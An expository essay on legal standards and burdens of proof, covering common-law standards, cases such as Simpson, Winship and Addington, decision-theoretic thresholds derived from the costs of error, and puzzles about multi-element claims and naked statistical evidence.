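# Standards of proof and burdens of proof as models of when an argument gives enough support

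## What standards and burdens of proof do

A standard of proof sets how strong the support for a claim must be before anyone may accept it. A burden of proof determines who loses if the support falls short. Both come from law, where courts use them to end disputes. Philosophers and computer scientists who study argument have since borrowed them for disputes outside court.

Standards and burdens of proof are needed because people often have to decide before they have all the arguments, and with arguments on both sides. A judge cannot leave a lawsuit open forever just because two witnesses disagree about a debt. The defendant does not have to pay while the case is open, so delay favors the defendant much as a winning verdict would.

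A more everyday example is the claim that nobody is home at a certain house. The family's car is usually in the drive when they are home, and the drive is empty, which is a pro argument (an argument for the claim). A radio is playing in the kitchen, which is a con argument (an argument against it), though people do go out and leave the radio on. Whether the claim has enough support depends on what someone is about to do. A courier deciding whether to take a parcel back to the depot can reasonably rely on the empty drive, but a fire crew deciding whether to search the bedrooms cannot.

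Now a neighbor mentions that the car has been at the mechanic's since Tuesday. The drive is still empty, but that is no longer much evidence that the family is out, and anyone who relied on it to conclude that they were out should withdraw the conclusion. An argument of this kind is defeasible, which means that new information can force people to withdraw its conclusion while they still accept its premises. With a deductively valid argument, only news that a premise is false could give people reason to withdraw the conclusion. For example, if the whole family is in Lisbon and the house is in Leeds, then nobody in the family is in the house.

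A well-known test in informal logic, the branch of philosophy that studies arguments in everyday language, requires a good argument's premises to be acceptable, relevant to the conclusion, and sufficient. Premises are sufficient if, once accepted, they together give enough support for the conclusion. Godden and Walton (2007) build their account on this test in *Advances in the Theory of Argumentation Schemes and Critical Questions*. Before the neighbor spoke, the argument from the empty drive did well on acceptability, because anyone could look, and on relevance, because the car's absence bears on where the family is. Sufficiency implies a threshold, but the test doesn't specify where it lies. The courier and the fire crew could therefore agree about every premise, and even about how strongly the premises supported the conclusion, and still disagree about whether that support was sufficient,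 without either of them reasoning badly.

Godden and Walton offer some help with critical questions, which are standard challenges to common types of defeasible argument. For an appeal to an expert, one such question is whether the person really is an expert in the field. They add that these questions cover only the usual ways such arguments fail, so an argument can survive all of them and still not be good enough. They also quote the philosopher J. Anthony Blair, who argues that it is a kind of inconsistency to accept the premises of a defeasible argument and point to nothing that would defeat it, yet deny that its conclusion is plausible. Someone who does this is in effect treating the less plausible as the more plausible. This seems right, but it supports the conclusion only as more plausible than not. The firefighter who searches the bedrooms can agree that the house is probably empty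 and still want stronger support before she skips the search. The idea of a sufficient argument doesn't by itself settle whether she is asking too much. A standard of proof can settle it, because it sets how much support is enough for a given kind of decision.

### The common-law standards

Courts in the common-law tradition, which began in England and spread to countries including the United States, have several such standards. The weakest is a scintilla of evidence. Any evidence for the claim meets it, however strong the evidence against it. Courts do not use this standard to decide who wins a lawsuit, but American judges have used it earlier in a case to decide whether a party has offered enough evidence to put an issue before a jury. Most of them now require more than a scintilla even for that.

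The next standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. It governs most civil lawsuits, such as a claim for money under a contract. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, publishes model jury instructions for trial judges. Under its *1.6 Burden of Proof*, a party proves a claim by persuading jurors that it is "more probably true than not true", and jurors must consider all the evidence, whichever side presented it.

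Clear and convincing evidence is a stricter standard. American courts require it, for example, in some fraud cases and before the state may end a parent's rights over a child. The Ninth Circuit's *1.7 Burden of Proof* describes it as evidence that leaves the juror with "a firm belief or conviction that it is highly probable" that the facts are as the party alleges.

Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the strictest standard, and the prosecution must meet it to obtain a criminal conviction. The Ninth Circuit's *6.5 Reasonable Doubt* defines it as proof that leaves jurors "firmly convinced the defendant is guilty". The proof need not exclude every possible doubt. A doubt is reasonable if it is based on reason and common sense and not purely on speculation, and it may come from the evidence or from a lack of it.

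The last two formulas are surprisingly similar. Both require the juror to be firmly convinced, either that a claim is highly probable (clear and convincing evidence) or that it is true (beyond reasonable doubt). Perhaps for this reason, the instruction on clear and convincing evidence adds that the standard is higher than preponderance and lower than reasonable doubt. The order of the standards is therefore much clearer than how much support each requires. None of the three wordings contains a number, although theorists have proposed numerical readings for all of them.

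### One event under several standards

The best-known illustration is the case of O.J. Simpson, the former football star. On October 3, 1995, a criminal jury acquitted him of murdering two people in 1994: Nicole Brown Simpson, his ex-wife, and Ronald Goldman, a friend of hers. The victims' families had sued him separately, and on February 4, 1997, a civil jury unanimously found him liable for the same deaths, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Two Trials*. Court TV puts the sum he had to pay at $33.5 million. A California appeals court affirmed the civil judgments in *Rufo v. Simpson* (2001).

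Simpson's criminal acquittal and the civil verdict against him do not contradict each other. As the newspaper The Spokesman-Review explained, the acquittal was not a finding of innocence. The criminal jurors decided that the evidence did not establish guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, while the civil jurors needed only to find it more likely than not that Simpson was responsible. Someone who thought he probably did it but was not sure should have voted to acquit him in the criminal trial and to hold him liable in the civil one.

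The case also involved the middle standard. Only $8.5 million of the award was compensation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Different Trial, Different Verdict*. The rest was punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment. A California jury may award them only if there is clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 3940. Punitive Damages* (2025) gives the current jury instruction on this requirement.

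The Simpson verdicts show that two standards of proof can give different but compatible answers about the same event. They are poor evidence that the standards caused the difference, because so much else changed between the trials. Maclean's (1997) reported that the criminal jurors came from mostly Black downtown Los Angeles and the civil jurors from mostly white Santa Monica, and that the civil jury saw very different evidence. Simpson testified before a jury for the first time in the civil case. He was on the stand for four days and could not explain the physical evidence against him.

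A much smaller case shows the effect of the standard more clearly. In 1967 a judge of the New York Family Court heard a charge that a 12-year-old boy had opened a locker and stolen $112 from a woman's pocketbook. The judge found against him. When the boy's lawyer objected that this was not proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but replied, "Our statute says a preponderance, and a preponderance it is." The boy went to a training school for eighteen months, with possible extensions until he turned eighteen. On the same evidence, the judge made a finding under one standard that, by his own account, he could not have made under the other.

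The boy's appeal became *In re Winship* (1970), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that juvenile courts, too, must have proof beyond a reasonable doubt before finding that a child has committed a crime. New York's highest court had called the difference between the two standards tenuous. The Supreme Court replied that the trial judge had evidently had no trouble telling them apart. That is a fair answer to the claim that the standards are mere words, though one judge's confidence doesn't show that another judge would have distinguished them in the same way.

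Justice John Marshall Harlan, concurring in *Winship*, also warned against misreading the weaker standard, preponderance of the evidence. He thought critics of the test were right when people took it as an instruction to weigh the quantity of evidence on each side. On his reading, judges or jurors applying the test must decide what they believe most probably happened, so ten witnesses do not outweigh one merely because there are more of them.

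### How much, from whom, and who decides

A standard of proof specifies how much support a claim needs, but not who must supply that support or who judges whether it has been supplied. People who speak loosely of "the burden of proof" often confuse these three questions.

When the evidence is exactly even, a claim fails the preponderance standard because it is no more probable than its denial. The denial would fail the same test, but one side still has to lose. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this situation in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The Department of Labor had been deciding benefits claims under two federal programs, one of them for miners with black lung disease, by its "true doubt" rule, under which the claimant won if the evidence balanced. The Court struck the rule down, so the claimant now loses on the same evidence, judged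 by the same standard.

The rule had moved the burden of persuasion, which is the risk of losing an issue if, at the end, the evidence on it does not meet the standard of proof. In a criminal trial the prosecution bears this burden on the question of guilt, so jurors who cannot make up their minds about the evidence should acquit.

The burden of production, which comes earlier, is the duty to bring forward some evidence on an issue or lose it without further consideration. The two burdens can fall on different sides. *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a summary of American law, gives the example of self-defense. In some places, the jury can consider self-defense only if the accused first produces enough evidence of it. The prosecution then bears the burden of persuading the jury that the accused did not act in self-defense. Requiring the accused to produce evidence first saves the prosecution from having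 to refute every imaginable excuse, but the prosecution still bears the risk of an unresolved doubt.

Terminology is a nuisance here. The article *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* uses "burden of proof" for roughly what textbooks call the burden of production, and its reason for having such a rule is practical. A common-law court does not go looking for evidence. It waits for the parties to present some, so there has to be a rule about whose job that is, and if the job is the plaintiff's and no evidence arrives, the plaintiff loses. (The philosopher Douglas Walton distinguishes several further burdens.)

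Lawyers call the person or body that settles disputed facts the fact-finder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence*, this is the jury or, in some types of case and in countries without juries, the judge. The fact-finder applies a standard of proof set by a legislature, a constitution or earlier court decisions. Even when there is a jury, the judge usually decides whether a party has met the burden of production.

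Justice Hugo Black's dissent in *Winship* was about who may set the standard. He argued that because the Constitution nowhere mentions reasonable doubt, New York's legislature was free to set a lower standard for juveniles. One can agree with him and still think preponderance a bad choice. Either way, there is good reason to keep the choice away from the fact-finder, because a judge who could pick the standard after hearing the evidence could often pick the verdict as well.

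### Why the law keeps more than one standard

Harlan's opinion in *Winship* gives a reason not to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt in every case, even if more certainty is better. A fact-finder cannot be certain what happened and can only form a stronger or weaker belief about what probably happened. Some of these beliefs will be wrong. In a criminal case, a mistake can mean convicting an innocent person or acquitting a guilty one, and the standard of proof affects how often each happens. Under a lower standard, fewer guilty people go free but more innocent people go to prison, and a higher standard has the opposite effect. Since changing the standard does not improve the evidence, the choice between standards is largely a choice between kinds of mistake, and Harlan concluded that it ought to reflect how bad a society thinks each kind is.

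He thought that in a private lawsuit over money, a mistake in the defendant's favor is generally no worse than one in the plaintiff's, and the preponderance standard fits that judgment. In a criminal case, he considered convicting an innocent person "far worse" than acquitting a guilty one.

Justice William Brennan's majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court gave more concrete reasons. A person on trial may lose their liberty and, if convicted, will certainly carry a stigma. Brennan also argued that the criminal law would lose moral force if people were left wondering whether the state condemns the innocent, and that people going about their ordinary lives should be able to trust that the state will not convict them without convincing a fact-finder of their guilt. This concern for public confidence involves more than the number of errors, since even a court that made very few mistakes could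 fail to meet it if the public had no grounds for trusting the verdicts.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the middle standard its fullest defense nine years later, in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington had a long history of mental illness, and his mother petitioned to have him committed to a state hospital indefinitely. He admitted that he was ill and did not contest the facts the state's witnesses reported, but he disputed that he was probably dangerous. The trial judge told the jury to look for "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence", and the jury found against him. On appeal, one Texas court held that the state needed proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and a higher Texas court held that a preponderance of the evidence was enough. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected both positions and required clear and convincing evidence.

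In Addington v. Texas (1979), the US Supreme Court described three standards of proof (preponderance of the evidence, clear and convincing evidence, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt) as points on a continuum that divide the risk of error between the parties. The two sides share the risk roughly equally under preponderance, while society takes almost all of it under reasonable doubt. The Court held that preponderance was too low a standard for committing someone to a psychiatric hospital, because confinement is too great a loss for the individual to bear half the risk. It was also concerned that a jury using that standard might commit a person because of a few episodes of odd behavior, which anyone may have.

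The Court did not require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as it had in *Winship*, partly because the consequences of error were different. Doctors and family keep watching a patient and can get a mistaken commitment corrected, and a seriously ill person whom a court wrongly releases is not simply better off, as a guilty person who goes free may be. The Court also considered what a state could prove. Whether someone is mentally ill and likely to be dangerous depends on how experts interpret the facts, while whether someone took $112, the question in *Winship*, is a specific fact that one can know. The Court doubted that a state could ever prove mental illness and likely danger beyond a reasonable doubt, and a standard that no evidence could meet would decide every case against the state.

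This second consideration can conflict with the first, and the *Addington* opinion gives no rule for weighing them against each other. Other courts have weighed the two differently. *Clear but Unconvincing* (2021), an article that revisits the case, notes that some courts have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt for civil commitment, citing the stigma of mental illness or the loss of liberty. They may do so because *Addington* set only a minimum standard. Their practice casts a little doubt on the worry that the stricter standard would be impossible to meet.

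The Court also acknowledged that it had found no directly relevant studies of how jurors understand the three formulas, and it suspected that they understood the middle one least well. It kept the distinction anyway, partly because a higher standard makes the seriousness of the decision clear to the fact-finder.

For ordinary civil cases, the current statement of the law is the U.S. Supreme Court's unanimous decision in *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025). EMD, a food distributor in the Washington, D.C. area, had paid its sales representatives no overtime. It argued that they were "outside salesmen", whom federal law exempts from overtime pay. EMD had the burden of proving this, and the dispute was over how convincing its proof had to be. The trial court had required clear and convincing evidence, following a rule that no other federal appeals court to consider the question had adopted.

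The Supreme Court held that a preponderance was enough. Preponderance is the default in American civil litigation. The Court listed three main grounds for departing from it: a statute sets a higher standard, the Constitution requires one (as in *Addington*), or the government is taking unusually coercive action against an individual, such as revoking citizenship.

The employees had argued that their case deserved a higher standard because the law protects a public interest in fair wages, and because employers hold much of the evidence while the workers who sue them may be poor. The Court argued from consistency, replying that the same is true of employment discrimination cases, where preponderance applies. Harlan had asked which error would be worse, but the Court in 2025 declined to compare the two errors for overtime claims and called such questions a policy debate. In civil cases, then,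 the comparison of errors mostly justifies the default rule, and judges do not repeat it in each lawsuit.

The employees also argued that they were not outside salesmen even under the lower standard. The trial court had found that they mainly carried out sales already made. The Supreme Court sent the employees' argument back to the court below. If they are right, the change of standard will not have affected who pays, because lowering the standard changes the outcome only when the evidence meets the lower standard but not the higher one.

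## Deriving a threshold from the costs of error

Justice Harlan argued in *Winship* that the choice of a standard should reflect how bad each kind of mistake is, but he did not explain how to derive a particular standard from that comparison. The law professor John Kaplan had done so in an article Harlan cited, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process" (1968), which applied decision theory, the study of how to choose when the results are uncertain, to verdicts. According to the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, Kaplan held that judges and jurors should decide by calculating expected benefits and costs, and that this assumption explains several features of criminal justice. His approach treats the support for a claim as a probability. Critics have disputed this since Tribe attacked it in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971).

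### From two costs to one number

The derivation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) sets out, starts from the two ways a criminal verdict can be wrong. Let p be the probability, on all the evidence, that the defendant is guilty. If the court convicts, there is a chance of 1 − p that the defendant is innocent. Multiplying that chance by the cost of convicting an innocent person gives the expected cost of a conviction, which is roughly the average cost per case if the court convicted in many cases like this one. If the court acquits, there is a chance of p that the defendant is guilty, and the expected cost is p times the cost of acquitting a guilty person. To keep expected costs down, the court should convict only if acquitting has the higher expected cost:

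p × (cost of acquitting a guilty person) > (1 − p) × (cost of convicting an innocent person)

Now let C be the cost of convicting an innocent person divided by the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Rearranging gives

p / (1 − p) > C

The left side is the odds of guilt. Solving for p turns the rule into a probability threshold:

p > C / (C + 1)

Nobody has to put an absolute figure on either mistake, because only the ratio between them matters.

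If the two mistakes are equally bad, C is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, the usual numerical reading of the preponderance standard. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, C is 9 and the threshold is 0.9. Suppose, in that case, that a defendant's probability of guilt is 0.85. Convicting has an expected loss of 0.15 × 9 = 1.35 and acquitting has an expected loss of 0.85 × 1 = 0.85, so the court should acquit, even though the defendant is very probably guilty. At a probability of 0.95, the expected loss is 0.45 for convicting and 0.95 for acquitting, so the court should convict.

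The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how bad one error is taken to be relative to the other. One numerical reading of clear and convincing evidence puts it at 0.75 to 0.8, which implies that wrongly accepting a claim is three to four times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. Ross reports in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the philosopher Larry Laudan once suggested a criminal standard of about 65%. That figure implies that convicting an innocent person is less than twice as bad as acquitting a guilty one.

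The best-known value of C comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in the 1760s that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If C is 10, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019), in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt*, also cite two earlier English jurists, John Fortescue, who preferred twenty to one (a threshold of about 0.95), and Matthew Hale, who preferred five to one (about 0.83). Taken literally, Blackstone's sentence sets only a minimum for C, since it implies that one wrongful conviction is worse than ten wrongful acquittals but not by how much.

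At least one American judge has made this conversion in an opinion. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Weinstein estimated that Blackstone would have put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at somewhat more than 90%. But Pi and colleagues found that courts have uniformly refused when defense lawyers asked them to read Blackstone's ratio to the jury. Pi and colleagues think judges should go further than reading out the ratio and give jurors a percentage.

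### Counting the good that correct verdicts do

So far the calculation includes only mistakes. Correct verdicts have value too, and later writers, including Erik Lillquist in 2002 and Laudan and Saunders in 2009, added it. Their version needs a utility, a number for how good or bad an outcome is, for each of the four possible outcomes. The court should then convict only if

p / (1 − p) > [U(innocent acquitted) − U(innocent convicted)] / [U(guilty convicted) − U(guilty acquitted)]

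The right side replaces C. Its numerator is what society loses when a court convicts an innocent defendant, and its denominator is what society loses when a court acquits a guilty one.

The values given to correct verdicts can change the threshold a great deal. Suppose someone gives a wrongful conviction −10, a wrongful acquittal −1 and both correct verdicts 0. The ratio is 10 and the threshold is about 0.91. If the same person gives each correct verdict +5, the ratio falls to 15/6, or 2.5, and the threshold to about 0.71.

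Pi and colleagues call this double counting, because they think the cost of a wrongful conviction is the lost benefit of a correct acquittal. The two numbers should therefore be the same size, and likewise for guilty defendants. Giving the correct verdicts +10 and +1 does bring the ratio back to 10. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, raises the more basic objection that a utility scale, like the Celsius scale, has no natural zero. Only ratios of differences are meaningful on such a scale, so calling one outcome ten times as bad as another makes no more sense than calling 20°C twice as hot as 10°C.

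DeKay's objection removes most of the difficulty. If the "cost" of convicting an innocent person means how much worse it is to convict that person than to acquit them, it already includes the benefit of the correct verdict, and the short formula is right. It is unclear whether Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio compares costs defined this way.

The longer formula also shows that some cases have no threshold, as Kaplan had already noticed. A jury might prefer to convict a defendant even if he is innocent, perhaps because he seems dangerous, and it would then convict at any probability of guilt. Or it might find the penalty too severe even for a guilty person and acquit at any probability.

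### Why a threshold does not fix the number of mistakes

DeKay showed that a threshold of 0.91 is compatible with any ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions, depending on how well juries distinguish guilty defendants from innocent ones and on how many defendants are guilty. The threshold therefore does not ensure that courts acquit ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict, which many people have read Blackstone's ratio as setting as a target.

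Suppose that 100 defendants each have a 0.85 probability of guilt. A court with a conviction threshold of 0.9 acquits all of them, so its only errors are about 85 wrongful acquittals. If each defendant has a 0.95 probability of guilt instead, the court convicts all of them, and its only errors are about five wrongful convictions.

To see what the threshold does achieve, suppose there is a more varied group of 100 defendants, ten at each probability of guilt from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, and that these probabilities are accurate. The table gives the expected results, counting one wrongful acquittal as one unit of cost.

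| Threshold | Innocent people convicted | Guilty people acquitted | All mistakes | Total cost if C is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 25 | 125 |
| 0.7 | 4.5 | 24.5 | 29 | 65 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 40.5 | 41 | 45 |

When C is 9, the formula gives a threshold of 0.9, and that row has the lowest cost. But the row has 81 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, not nine.

A threshold of 0.5 leads to the fewest expected mistakes in any group of defendants, as long as the probabilities are accurate. If a defendant is guilty with probability p, convicting is a mistake with probability 1 − p and acquitting is a mistake with probability p. A court with a threshold of 0.9 acquits everyone between 0.5 and 0.9, although each of those acquittals is more likely to be wrong than a conviction would be. Proof beyond a reasonable doubt therefore increases the expected number of wrong verdicts,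 and on this account it is justified only because wrongful convictions are much worse than wrongful acquittals.

Lillquist imagined his own group of defendants, in which a threshold of only 0.7 gives 44 wrongful acquittals and three wrongful convictions, a ratio more favorable to defendants than Blackstone's. Pi and colleagues reply that his figures are very strange. He includes seven defendants whom the jurors think only 5% likely to be guilty, yet four of them are guilty. This criticism of his example is fair, but his conclusion still holds, because the ratio misses its target even when every probability is accurate.

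In real courts they are unlikely to be. The rules of evidence keep some relevant information from jurors, who also do not know how prosecutors chose which cases to bring. The standard itself may affect who goes to trial. Daniel Epps, whose argument Ross reports, thinks a high standard encourages guilty defendants to reject plea deals.

Inferring the threshold from the rate of wrongful convictions is just as risky. Studies of exonerations suggest that about 5% of convictions at trial are wrong. Laudan (2013) reports in *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior* that legal scholars routinely use that figure to infer the standard courts apply. The inference fails because most convicted defendants may have a probability of guilt well above the threshold. If nine in ten had a 0.99 probability of guilt and the rest had 0.6, about 5% would be innocent, even though the courts were convicting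 people at 0.6.

Wrongful acquittals are even harder to count. In *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, Laudan (2015) starts by assuming that half of the people acquitted at trial are guilty and suspects that the true share is higher, but this is conjecture.

### One standard or many

If the threshold depends on C, the standard of proof should apparently differ between crimes whenever C does. A more serious crime doesn't necessarily have a different C, because C is a ratio. Convicting an innocent person of murder does far more harm than convicting one of petty theft, but acquitting a murderer is also far worse than acquitting a thief. If both harms are a hundred times as great, C is the same. Kaplow uses this point in *Burden of proof* against the idea that high stakes alone call for a stricter standard.

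However, the harms of wrongful conviction and wrongful acquittal need not rise together. Ross (2023), in *Criminal Proof*, thinks it would be a great coincidence if their ratio were the same for every crime. Some offenders are more likely than others to offend again, which makes acquitting them worse. Punishment also has a maximum. Someone who bombs a crowded square may receive the same sentence as someone who kills one person, so the harm of wrongly punishing the accused levels off while the danger of releasing a guilty person keeps growing with the seriousness of the crime. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal for theft but only twice as bad for a bombing, the threshold is 0.91 for theft and 0.67 for the bombing.

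In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Laudan (2018) accepts this kind of conclusion and proposes a lower standard for serial offenders than for first-time defendants. Ross finds it unacceptable that a court might need less evidence to convict someone of murder than of petty theft, and he takes this as a sign that the costs of error are the wrong basis for a standard. He argues that a guilty verdict gives a community permission to blame someone, so the evidence must always be strong enough for a rational observer to believe the person is guilty. Above that minimum, he would require stronger proof where the punishment is harsher, but he would never lower the standard on the grounds that an acquittal would be dangerous.

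Ross finds some support in a study by Bindler and Hjalmarsson of more than 200,000 historic cases. When England stopped executing people or transporting them overseas for certain crimes, conviction rates for those crimes rose markedly. Perhaps juries had wanted stronger evidence when the penalty was worse, though they may also have been refusing to impose penalties they thought unjust, regardless of the evidence. Ross's proposal avoids the result he dislikes, but because only one of the two mistakes can move the standard, courts would acquit more guilty people of the crimes with the harshest punishments. These are often the crimes where a wrongful acquittal does the most damage.

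By contrast, Picinali (2013), in *Two Meanings of 'Reasonableness'*, defends a uniform standard on the ground that jurors deciding what happened are reasoning about what is true, not about what to do. In that kind of reasoning, how much someone wants or fears an outcome does not affect how reasonable a doubt is. If a shaky identification leaves a reasonable doubt about who stole a bicycle, an equally shaky one leaves the same doubt about who committed a murder.

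This is a good reason for jurors not to adjust the meaning of "reasonable" to the charge. It is a weaker reason for legislatures to keep a single standard, because someone still has to decide how much doubt to allow in a conviction, and they can't work that out from evidence about the crime.

Lillquist would leave the adjustment to jurors, and he thinks the vague wording of the reasonable-doubt standard helps them make it. Pi and colleagues object that jurors who hear the same case differ widely in the threshold they apply, and that if jurors are meant to choose a threshold, judges should tell them so. They also expect C to vary less than Lillquist supposes, since punishments tend to increase with the harm a crime does. They would rather use flexible sentencing to account for the details of a particular case.

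In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected adjusting the standard of proof in individual cases. It reasoned, in a passage that DeKay quotes, that the parties and the fact-finder must know from the outset how the law divides the risk of error. In the same decision, the Court set the clear and convincing standard for ending a parent's rights. A legislature or a high court can thus vary the standard by type of case without letting anyone choose it after hearing the evidence. English civil law varies the standard less. Ross notes that the balance of probabilities applies both to a dispute over an overgrown hedge and to removing an at-risk child from the family home.

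Criminal law keeps one official standard but varies the difficulty of conviction in other ways. The U.S. Constitution requires two witnesses, or a confession in open court, to convict someone of treason. Teichman (2018) describes how the law also makes conviction easier, through offenses that are easier to prove and carry lighter punishments. The prosecution must still prove such an offense beyond a reasonable doubt, but it can convict someone it could not have proved guilty of the more serious crime.

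## Why a high probability may not be enough

Weighing the harms of different errors gives a threshold only if a high enough probability is all that a standard of proof requires. Many philosophers and lawyers deny that probability is enough, for two main reasons. First, a legal claim usually has several parts, and each part can pass the threshold when the whole claim does not. Second, some evidence makes a claim very probable but still seems a poor basis for a verdict.

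### Claims with several parts

Suppose a woman sues a delivery company over a broken fence. Her claim requires her to prove two separate facts, which lawyers call elements: that the company's van hit the fence, and that the fence was hers and not her neighbor's. The evidence makes each element 0.7 probable. If the preponderance standard means a probability above 0.5, she has proved both. But the two facts are independent, since whether the van hit the fence has no bearing on who owns it. The probability that both are true is therefore 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49.

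The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this difficulty in 1977. Common-law courts seem to accept that someone who has proved every element of a claim has proved the claim, but this does not follow on the probabilistic reading. In 100 lawsuits like this one, both elements would be true in about 49, only one in 42, and neither in 9, so a court that always found for the plaintiff would be wrong in 51.

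Any argument with several uncertain premises loses probability in the same way. If five independent premises each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For that to reach 0.9, each premise would need a probability of about 0.98. A reader who finds each premise highly probable on its own may therefore think the argument is much safer than it is.

Multiplying the probabilities is right only if the premises are independent. If the premises tend to be true or false together, perhaps because they all rely on one witness, the probability that all five are true can be as high as 0.9. If they tend to be false in different cases, it can be as low as 0.5.

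The probability of the conclusion can also differ from the probability of the premises. The woman has no claim if the fence was not hers, but a conclusion can be true even when a premise offered for it is false. If the argument is deductively valid, the conclusion is therefore at least 0.59 probable. The minimum is lower for a defeasible argument. If true premises would make the conclusion 0.9 probable, the minimum is about 0.53 (0.59 × 0.9).

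The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews several replies from legal probabilists, who use probability theory to model proof. The statistician Philip Dawid proposed measuring support by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. He argued that, by this measure, several independent testimonies together give more support than any one of them. Rafal Urbaniak replied that a combined claim can still have a lower ratio than one of its parts. For example, if two parts start at even odds and the evidence for them has ratios of 10 and 1.5, the ratio for the combined claim is 3.6.

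Edward Cheng proposes that courts compare the plaintiff's claim with each specific alternative to it. In the fence case, the plaintiff's version has a probability of 0.49. The alternative in which the fence was hers but the van was not the company's has a probability of 0.21, as does the one in which the van was the company's but the fence was the neighbor's. The version in which she is wrong on both points has a probability of 0.09. She wins because her version is more probable than any single alternative. Urbaniak objects that Cheng has split the defense into three, when the company needs only the claim that at least one element is false, which has a probability of 0.51. The objection is stronger when the elements are less probable. If each has a probability of 0.6, she still wins, by 0.36 to 0.24, although her version is 64% likely to be false.

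A simpler reply is to apply the threshold to the whole claim in light of all the evidence. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, who oppose legal probabilism, favor judging the case as a whole, and probabilists can do the same. The woman then loses at 0.49. That seems the better result if standards of proof exist to limit mistakes, since rulings for plaintiffs like her would be more often wrong than right. The conjunction problem is then an objection to checking a claim part by part, not to the threshold.

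### Blue Bus, Gatecrasher and Prisoner

The second objection, which is harder to answer, concerns naked statistical evidence. This is evidence only about how common something is in a group, not about the particular event. Three imaginary cases dominate the discussion.

In the Blue Bus case, which Tribe described in 1971, a bus runs down Mrs. Brown, who is color-blind. Nobody else saw the accident. The Blue Bus company owns 80% of the buses in town and Red Bus owns the rest, so it is 80% likely that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her. Most people think she should not win on that evidence alone. The case is meant to show that a probability well above 0.5 does not meet even the ordinary civil standard.

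In Cohen's Gatecrasher example, 1,000 people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them have paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and no witness can identify who paid. They sue one spectator, who is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying. The margin is tiny, but the bigger problem is that the same evidence applies equally to everyone there. If it is enough against one spectator, it is enough against all 1,000, and the organizers could collect from the 499 who everyone agrees had paid.

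Charles Nesson's Prisoner case (1979) raises the same problem in criminal law. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill a guard. One takes no part, but there is no evidence about which one. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet it seems wrong to convict any of them. The case is meant to show that raising the threshold for conviction does not solve the problem. With a threshold of 99.5%, the court would acquit, but if there were 1,000 prisoners and only one was innocent, each would be 99.9% likely to be guilty and the court would convict.

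The Blue Bus example is based on a real case. As Martin Smith recounts in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, a bus forced a Massachusetts driver into a parked car in 1941 and did not stop. Rapid Transit was the only company with a line on that street. In 1945 the state's highest court accepted that the "mathematical chances" might somewhat favor the driver's claim, but agreed that this was not enough for her to win.

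These cases are puzzling because courts rely on other evidence that is more likely to mislead them. Gardiner's *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence* describes two versions of an accident involving a taxi. In the first, the victim could not see the taxi's color, and the Red Taxi company runs 75% of the taxis in town. In the second, Red Taxi runs only half of them, but the victim says the taxi was red, and tests show that she gets the color right 70% of the time. Courts are much more likely to find Red Taxi liable in the second version, although the probability that the taxi was red is lower.

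The cost calculation gives no reason to object to deciding these cases on the numbers. If both bus companies drive equally well, holding Blue Bus liable for every unwitnessed accident would be right four times out of five. Anyone who objects must think that a standard of proof has some purpose besides reducing the cost of mistakes.

### Defending the threshold

Revisionists accept the unwelcome verdicts and reject the intuitions against them. They point to research showing that eyewitnesses and fingerprint examiners are often unreliable, and argue that preferring their testimony to statistical evidence is an unjustified bias. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few writers have taken this position.

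Ross (2021), in *Justice in epistemic gaps*, argues that courts should sometimes assign liability on statistics alone, because refusing can be a serious injustice to the person harmed. Some of his examples come from lawsuits over drugs. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), several companies had sold the same drug, and a woman whose cancer was linked to it could not show which company's product was responsible. California's highest court allowed liability according to market share. Each company would pay its share of the damages, which is less harsh than making Blue Bus pay for every unwitnessed accident. Ross's argument is a good reason to doubt the usual verdict in Blue Bus, where Mrs. Brown bears the whole cost if nobody pays. It is harder to extend to Prisoner, because a conviction blames and punishes someone and does little to compensate anyone.

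Other probabilists agree that the defendants should win and look for an explanation that keeps the threshold. One explanation is that the probability depends on an arbitrary choice of which group to put the defendant in. If 3% of smokers but only 0.1% of people who exercise regularly have lung cancer, neither figure gives the probability for a smoker who exercises. A spectator at the rodeo may also belong to the group of people who have never trespassed. But every kind of evidence involves such a choice. A nervous witness can give a detailed account, and witnesses who give detailed accounts may be right more often than nervous ones.

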